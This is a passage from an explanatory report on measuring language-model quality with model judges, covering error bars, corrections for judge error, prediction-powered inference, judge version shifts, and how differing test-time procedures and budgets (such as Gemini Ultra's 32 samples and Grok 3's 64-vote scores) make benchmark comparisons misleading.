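Tests with answer keys provide another check, because their scores don't depend on preferences that a judge might share with the selector. In Li and colleagues' tests, merging six answers from the best model for each subject raised accuracy by 2.9 points on general knowledge, 3.1 on code and 0.2 on maths. On AlpacaEval, merging raised WizardLM's win rate by 12.6 points. Accuracy and win rates use different scales, and the models differed, so the smaller accuracy gains don't show that most of the AlpacaEval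 gain was false. Merging may help more with open-ended requests, where a response can include good points from several drafts. Only blind human comparisons on those requests, with many more than 60 pairs, could show how much of the gain readers would notice.

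## Estimating true quality from judge verdicts

A judged score can differ from a system's true quality because the test covers only some of the instructions users might give, and because the judge gets some verdicts wrong. Testers can estimate the sampling error from the verdicts alone, but they need trusted labels, usually from people, to estimate the judge's error.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the instructions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If a share p of n outputs pass, the standard error and the 95% interval are

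$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\qquad p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

A score of 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of 1.76 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 53.5%. If the verdicts can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as a judge's probabilities do, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, and it is usually smaller.

Both formulas assume that the instructions are independent. MT-Bench's 160 grades come from only 80 conversations, so they carry less information than grades for 160 separate questions. Miller proposes calculating the standard error over groups of related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Evaluations often omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's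 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

A system that samples its outputs would also get a slightly different score on a second run. Testers can generate K outputs per instruction and average their verdicts. The variance of the score is then

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where x is a system's long-run average score on an instruction, and σ² is the variance between runs on that instruction. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four runs then halve the variance, which narrows the interval for 805 instructions from ±3.5 points to ±2.4. No number of runs could bring it below ±2.0, because the choice of instructions still matters. Treating the four runs as 3,220 independent results would give ±1.7, which is too narrow. Miller advises against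 lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since that changes the system.

When two systems answer the same instructions, testers should compare them instruction by instruction. Suppose system A passes 60% of the 805 instructions and system B passes 66%. Both pass 412, only B passes 119, only A passes 71, and both fail the rest. With d as the difference between the two verdicts on an instruction,

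$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

With pairing, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the interval for B's lead runs from 2.6 to 9.3 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of instructions would give a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval from 1.3 to 10.7. Pairing narrows the interval because the systems tend to do poorly on the same instructions.

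The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level. In this example that is 4.8 points, so a test with 805 instructions would often fail to detect a real improvement of two or three points.

Comparing many systems creates more chances for a false finding. Six systems make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false winner 54% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore recommends combining paired comparisons with a correction for the number of tests.

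### Correcting for the judge's errors

B's six-point lead is too large to be sampling error (p < 0.001), but the judge may have made different mistakes on the two systems' outputs.

For pass/fail verdicts, two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes. Specificity, Sp, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge passes θ × Se of all outputs correctly and (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) by mistake. The observed pass rate is therefore

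$$p = \theta\, Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose B is the same model as A but uses best-of-N selection. The selector sometimes picks a bad output that looks convincing, so the judge fails 70% of A's bad outputs but only 60% of B's:

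| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 60% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Calculation | (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) | (0.66 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) |
| True pass rate | 50% | 52% |

B's six-point lead shrinks to two points. If the judge had been as strict with B's bad outputs as with A's, B would have scored 61.2%, so the judge's lower specificity on B's outputs added 4.8 points to its score.

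If testers measured the judge's error rates on A's outputs and used them for both systems, the comparison would get worse. B's corrected score would be (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60%, and its lead would grow to ten points. Lee and colleagues show that error rates can carry over to a test with a different share of good outputs, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a new test-time procedure can change both.

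Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even a judge with 85% agreement can score a system up to 15 points too high or too low. Without further information about the judge's errors, we can be certain that it ranks two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled outputs, which adds uncertainty. With m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs in the labelled set, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

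$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

The denominator is the square of Youden's J, where J = Se + Sp − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. The correction is therefore very uncertain when the judge's J is low.

With 100 labels of each kind, A's corrected score is 50% ± 10.6 points, compared with ±3.4 for its raw score. If B has its own set of 200 labels, the interval for its two-point lead is wider than ±15 points. Even if testers knew the error rates exactly, 805 instructions would leave an uncertainty of about ±6 points. After the correction, the evidence for B is weak, and testers still can't tell which system is better.

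Human labels alone on 200 randomly chosen outputs would give a narrower interval for A, ±6.9 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave a corrected score with lower variance than the human labels alone. But on AlpacaEval data, GPT-4.1 mini did better than human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, its accuracy has to be above about 85% for this correction to beat averaging the human labels.

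### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels directly and adds information from the judge. Testers draw a random sample of n outputs from one system, and both people and the judge assess them. The judge alone assesses another N outputs. The simplest estimate is the judge's pass rate on the N outputs plus the average difference between the human and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on the n outputs.

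Suppose people label 200 of A's 805 outputs and pass 51% of them, while the judge passes 62% of the same 200 and 60% of the other 605. The judge's pass rate was 11 points too high on the labelled outputs, so the estimate of A's true pass rate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

This version can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. A weighted version avoids that:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_{N} - \bar j_{n})$$

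Here h̄ is the human pass rate on the labelled outputs, and the j̄ terms are the judge's pass rates on the N unlabelled and n labelled outputs. When λ is 1, the result is the simple estimate, and when λ is 0 the judge has no influence. The best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,j)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(j)}$$

For a judge with A's error rates, λ is about 0.47, and the estimate is 51 + 0.47 × (60 − 62) = 50.1%. The interval is ±5.9 points, compared with ±6.9 from the human labels alone and ±7.2 from the simple version.

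Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared these methods on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
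|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. With a judge this poor, it is safest to rely on the human labels or find a better judge. On maths questions, where the judge did better, prediction-powered inference estimated a difference of −0.9 points when the true difference was +0.3, while using shared error rates gave −8.9.

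Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, testers shouldn't use the same error rates for both systems. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that using the same rates is safe, as the maths results show.

### The limit on saving labels

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving has a limit. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts on a system's outputs, the judge can multiply the value of each label by at most

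$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For system A, ρ² is 0.375 and τ is 1.6, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as 320 human labels alone, however many outputs the judge assesses. No unbiased method that uses only human and judge verdicts can exceed this limit when the outputs to be labelled are chosen at random.

Their main theorem applies to judges that are no better than the system they evaluate, in the sense that they agree with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time but at a rate no higher than the system's true score. Then ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ at most 2, so a judge can cut the number of labels needed by at most half.

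An example shows why a seemingly good judge helps so little. Suppose 900 of a system's 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are incorrect, and the judge labels 90% of each kind accurately. It flags 90 of the incorrect answers, but also 90 of the correct ones. Half of its flags are false alarms, and τ is only 1.64.

The theorem covers fewer pairwise comparisons. A judge with 80% agreement doesn't meet its condition when the system's true win rate is 50%. But the general formula still applies, and it gives a τ of 1.56 if the judge's errors are symmetrical. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, τ was below 2 for all six models. With pass/fail verdicts on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

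Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than answering, for example when the judge has a good reference answer. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the upper limit on τ rises from 2 to 8. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass/fail verdicts can also help. In one test, this raised τ slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

Choosing which outputs to label more carefully may save some labels too. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) picks a subset on which the judge's agreement with other models is similar to its agreement on the full set. With this method, estimating a judge's correlation with people took 32.5% fewer labels. However, the method measures the judge's reliability, not the quality of the system being evaluated.

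### Error rates known only roughly

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the true ones. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to limit the effect of these errors with constrained maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimates the true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity by finding the values that together make the observed verdicts most probable. The constrained version restricts sensitivity and specificity to a plausible range.

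The human labels determine the range allowed for the judge's specificity. If the judge catches 16 of 20 bad outputs, its estimated specificity is 80%. Shen and colleagues would start by assuming that every value is equally likely, then calculate a 75% credible interval, here about 67% to 87%. The method then combines the human labels with all the judge's verdicts, but restricts specificity to that interval. More labels make the interval narrower.

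The true specificity may be outside the interval, so the method adds some bias but reduces variance. On two datasets, about toxic comments and unsafe responses, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. A version that estimated error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. These reductions make the typical error about 5% and 16% smaller.

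The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version with fixed error rates and show that wrong values for those rates cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. Their proofs don't cover the version in the experiments, which uses the same labels to set the range and to estimate the score. Both datasets have yes-or-no labels, so the results may not carry over to graded judgments.

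### Replacing the judge

Replacing the judge changes the error rates for every system. Suppose a new judge keeps a sensitivity of 0.9 on system A's outputs but raises specificity from 0.7 to 0.85. A's observed score falls from 60% to 52.5%, although its outputs and its true pass rate of 50% have not changed.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how much judges improve from one version to the next. They evaluated four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on four sets of labelled examples. They compared each pair of neighbouring versions with McNemar tests, which use only the examples that exactly one of the two judges got right.

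After correction for 18 tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B significantly improved accuracy, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases was significant. On PandaLM, accuracy was almost the same for Qwen3 1.7B (77.9%) and 32B (76.9%). The best judge differed between LLMBar, PandaLM and Arena votes.

Stronger judges in the study had less position bias, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

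The software around a judge can also affect its measured accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points. But their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They recommend saving the raw responses and reporting how many verdicts the program could read.

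Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at the scores themselves. They had old and new versions of three judges grade the same research proposals, and identified three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- If the new judge is more lenient or stricter but keeps the order of the outputs, testers can convert the old scores.
- If it changes the order, they need to rescore the old outputs.
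- If it stops distinguishing between outputs, they shouldn't use it for that task.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. Even so, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, some probably because of random variation. A conversion formula fixed the average shift but explained less than 8% of the remaining differences between individual proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge with about 200 verdicts on a varied set of reference examples before using it.

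Making old scores comparable with new ones therefore requires the old outputs. The new judge has to assess them with the same prompt and scoring rules that it will use for new systems. Testers also need trusted labels on a random sample of each system's outputs to estimate the new judge's errors. They can reuse existing human labels, because those don't depend on the judge. If the old outputs are gone, testers can convert the old scores using an average conversion estimated from other systems, but this is only a rough substitute because the judges' errors may differ by system.

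A provider can also update a judge without telling its users. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects this by having the current judge regularly reassess a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes in the evaluated system can't affect those examples, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. Its statistical test remains valid when testers check it after every new verdict. An ordinary test repeated in that way gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

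## Comparing scores from different test-time procedures

Scores from the same test and the same judge can still be hard to compare, because one system may have reasoned longer, sampled more answers or merged several drafts. The best-known disputes about this concern questions with fixed answers, where the judge can't be the source of the problem.

### Gemini Ultra and 32 samples

In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90.04% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Google's blog post compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?* pointed out that the two models were tested differently. GPT-4 saw five worked examples in its prompt and answered once, while Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for each question.

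Google's procedure had a further step. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the system submitted the majority answer. Otherwise it submitted the answer that the model found most likely without reasoning. Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions. The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, also gives results in which both models used the same procedure:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead, points |
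|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% | −2.3 |
| 32 chains of thought with the threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

Gemini Ultra led only under the last procedure, which Google introduced in the same report. With that procedure on both sides its lead was still 2.7 points, compared with the 3.6 in the blog post. The choice of procedure therefore mattered more than the mismatch that critics noticed. (GPT-4's 86.4% is OpenAI's own figure, so the second row may also reflect differences between two test set-ups.)

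The report has a similar mismatch on school maths problems. Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% with a majority vote over 32 answers. The results table lists GPT-4's 92.0% under chain of thought with five examples and doesn't mention a vote, although Google describes the technique as the same in the text.

Microsoft researchers responded within days, raising GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.10% with an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt+, according to the news site The Decoder. GPT-4's scores now ranged from 84.2% to 90.1%, a wider spread than any gap between the two models in the table.

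### Grok 3 and 64 votes

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, a school maths competition. The model had attempted each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, a method known as cons@64. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists the scores at issue:

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
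| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | not given |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing scores from 64 attempts with scores from one. With one attempt each, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI had followed OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix disagrees, because OpenAI had given 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with one. A comparison with unequal attempts can be sound if the losing system gets the extra ones.

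Voting also reversed the ranking of xAI's two models. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins the vote, and the score for that problem rises from 0.4 to 1. If the other 60% of attempts all give the same wrong answer, the score falls to 0. Grok 3's wrong answers probably varied more than Grok 3 mini's.

xAI did publish the one-attempt scores, but its charts were hard to read. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* asked what the shaded parts of the bars meant and noted that, without exact details, readers couldn't know what each model had cost to run.

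### What carries over to open-ended outputs

Changing the procedure can reverse a ranking in judged tests too. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 70B ranked below Qwen1.5-110B when each answered alone but above it after merging.

A system can't simply count votes on open-ended answers, so it needs a selector or an aggregator, which requires extra compute and can introduce errors.

A higher score also means different things in the two cases. Gemini Ultra's rise from 84.0% to 90.0% meant that more of its answers were right. If a judged win rate rises by six points after selection, some of the rise may come from longer answers or from preferences that the selector shares with the judge, even when both systems have the same budget.

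### The product or an equal budget

Some people think testers should score the product as customers buy it, including any tools and extra agents it uses at test time. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that on this test of expert questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4% by itself, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% as Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won’t reveal its system prompt*, notes that Heavy was available only on a $300-a-month plan. Someone deciding whether to pay for that plan needs the 44.4% score and has no reason to care how many agents produced it.

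The product score doesn't show a customer whether xAI has the better model, since a rival might do just as well with the same test-time procedure. The score also has to measure something people can use. The 93.3% for Grok 3 was a poor choice by that standard, because xAI's announcement offered users a Think button but no 64-sample vote.

Others want to compare systems at equal budgets to see which model or method uses resources better. Researchers who propose a new way of merging drafts need this comparison, as do companies that plan to build their own procedure around a rented model.

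The difficulty is deciding what should be equal. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, count tokens in two ways. For N complete answers written in parallel, with lengths |y₁| to |y_N|,

$$\text{total tokens} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{sequential tokens} = \max_i |y_i|$$

Total tokens measure the computation, and sequential tokens measure the shortest possible wait. Eight answers of 1,000 tokens each, generated in parallel, use 8,000 total tokens but only 1,000 sequential tokens. A single reasoning trace of 8,000 tokens is 8,000 by both measures.

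Comparing models by monetary cost gives yet another result. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that, on a group of seven benchmarks, OpenAI's o1 wrote eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o (44 million to 5.5 million) but cost 25 times as much to test ($2,767 to $109).

A test-time budget can favour one model over another even when it is equal in every unit. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight open models on maths and science questions with fixed answers, and no procedure was best for all of them. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time when its reasoning was long by its own standards and 22% when it was short. DeepSeek-R1 was right 48% of the time with long reasoning and 61% with short. A tight limit on reasoning length would probably hurt Qwen3-32B more than DeepSeek-R1.

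### Plotting score against cost

Testers can avoid choosing one budget by running each system at several settings and plotting its score against the money, tokens or time used. A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other setting scores at least as high with less of that resource, or higher with the same amount. Readers can then find the highest-scoring system for their own budget.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives such a series for an OpenAI model released in September 2026. The score is from the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests:

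| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium adds nine points and three and a half minutes, while going from extra high to max adds only two points and takes almost ten minutes longer. A rival that scored 54 in seven minutes would score below Astra's best, but it would be the better choice for anyone who can't wait eight minutes.

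If one system's curve of score against cost is above another's everywhere, the choice between them doesn't depend on the budget. For example, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of OpenAI's Terra, a setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or equally well for less. When curves cross, no system is best overall. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* concluded this about an earlier group of models and recommended o3 for accuracy but Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost.

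These charts usually have a logarithmic cost axis because prices differ so much. In one that Willison describes, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about $0.028 per task, while the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses such charts. A straight line on one means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost, though it can look like steady progress. If 10 more points cost ten times as much, 20 more points cost a hundred times as much.

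Longer reasoning can also lower scores. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions that included irrelevant numbers, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. A tester who ran only the highest setting would have underrated the model.

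On open-ended tests, a judge's preference for length can also make the curve rise when the answers are no better.

### What evaluators publish

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports a separate result for each effort setting, along with the cost and time per task. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* bases the cost on the tokens a model used, so a wordy model costs more than a concise one with the same token prices. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $6.24 per task. Epoch AI, a research group, also includes the effort setting in the model's name in its data, as in "GPT-5.4 Pro (xhigh)".

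The company's open-ended tests disclose their judges, too. These details come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in its version for November 2026:

| Test | Judges, with effort settings | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (business projects), pairwise part | Claude Opus 5 (high), GPT-5.6 Sol (medium), Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | One judge per comparison |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | The same three | One judge per comparison |
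| Harvey LAB-AA (legal documents) | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 (all medium) | All three grade every criterion |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) | One judge grades every criterion |

A "panel" of judges can refer to different procedures. On the legal test, three judges grade each criterion and the company averages their verdicts. On the first two tests, it draws one judge from the panel for each comparison, which spreads the judges' biases across the test but doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

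Disclosure also helps readers see when scores shouldn't be compared. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and gives models the original PDF files. Artificial Analysis uses a different judge and supplies extracted text, plus page images for models that can read them. It warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort had a rating of 1720 on AA-Briefcase at $17.79 per task, compared with 1574 at $22.30 for Claude Fable 5. Opus scored higher and cost less, so the comparison between these two settings doesn't depend on budget. But the same setting name can mean very different amounts of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 5 averaged 103, 91 and 76 turns per task at its top three settings, while the older Opus 4.8 averaged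 55 at "max".

Developers now report some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Including the times makes the comparison much more informative. OpenAI also updated Codex, the software that runs the model, and attributes a 1.9-fold gain in speed to the new model and the Codex update together, so someone who uses the model with other software may not see the same gain. For judged writing or advice, readers would also need to know the judge and its settings.

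### One model, four procedures

Suppose one model answers an open-ended test in four ways. Each instruction is 100 tokens long and each answer is 500. The prices, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

The thinking answer starts with a trace of 1,500 tokens. For best-of-8, the model also acts as the selector and grades each candidate in a separate call, writing ten tokens each time. For the merged answer, it writes four drafts and combines them in a fifth call. The same judge compares every submitted answer with the same baseline, and its own cost isn't included. The win rates are invented:

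| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Sequential tokens written | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 2.6¢ | 50% |
| Thinking answer | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10.1¢ | 58% |
| Best-of-8 | 16 | 5,600 | 4,080 | 510 | 26.0¢ | 56% |
| Merged answer | 5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 15.0¢ | 60% |

With 5¢ to spend per request, only the single answer is affordable. With 12¢ the thinking answer is best, and with 15¢ or more the merged answer is. Best-of-8 costs the most and ranks third, but if its calls can run in parallel, it takes hardly longer than a single answer. That makes it the best choice when users can't wait for more than 600 tokens.

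Now suppose a rival model with the same prices wins 54% with a single answer. The first developer can advertise a lead of 60% to 54%, and the rival can advertise a lead of 54% to 50%. Both claims are true, but neither shows how well the rival would do with merging.

To measure what a procedure adds, testers need a baseline that differs only in that respect. For best-of-8, the baseline is a random choice from the same eight candidates. Suppose the candidates average 48% because the system sampled them at a higher temperature than the single answer. Selection then adds eight points and the higher temperature removes two, but the table shows only the net gain of six.

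Merging raised the win rate by ten points over a single answer, but it also gave the system a second pass at the text and cost almost six times as much. Having the model revise one draft would show how much the second pass contributes. Testers could also spend the same 15¢ on a longer thinking trace, which would allow about 2,980 written tokens in all. If that also wins 60% of the time, merging has no win-rate advantage at this price, though it may still be faster.

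The baseline for thinking mode is the same model given the same prompt with thinking off. To compare two models, testers should use the same test-time procedure for both, preferably at several compute budgets.

### Details that make scores comparable

A report should state these details alongside a score:

- The exact model and the service that ran it. Otherwise a difference between providers can look like a difference between models. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for this because the same model can have different accuracy on different services.
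- The prompt, the number of samples and the rule for combining them. Without these, readers could take Gemini Ultra's 90.04% and GPT-4's 86.4% for results of the same procedure.
- The score for a single answer as well as the combined one. This would keep readers from mistaking the benefit of 64 votes for a better model.
- The effort setting and the tokens actually used. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the reasoning budget they requested and the length of the reasoning, so equal settings can conceal unequal budgets.
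- All calls, tokens and waiting time, including rejected drafts and the selector's work. If a report counts only the submitted text, best-of-8 appears to cost the same as a single answer.
- The prices and their date. Artificial Analysis revised its cost method in July 2026, which slightly raised its estimates, so an old cost and a new one can differ when the model's token use hasn't changed.
- The selector or aggregator, and any rubric or reference answer it saw. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it had help that ordinary users won't have, or whether it is closely related to the judge.
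- The text that the judge saw. If one system's reasoning trace reached the judge and another's didn't, the verdicts may reflect the trace instead of the answer.
- The judge's version, effort setting and prompt, the order of the answers and the rule for combining verdicts. GDPval-AA used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge in an earlier version, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and now uses three other models. A change in a system's rating could come from the new judges.
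- The version of the test. Willison quoted an index score of 61 for GPT-6 Astra, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On September 9 Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two models level at 53, and Astra's score was later 57. The index had presumably changed, so comparing scores from different dates could show progress or decline that never happened.
- The baseline or fixed point of the scale. In GDPval-AA v2, a rating of 1000 stood for human work. Version 2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so a rating from one version means something else in the other.
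- The number of procedures or private variants that the developer tried. Reporting only the best of many turns lucky noise into an apparent improvement.
- The number of instructions and runs, the uncertainty, and the treatment of failed runs. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis counts errors and missing attempts as zero. A report that drops them would overrate a system that often crashes or runs out of time.
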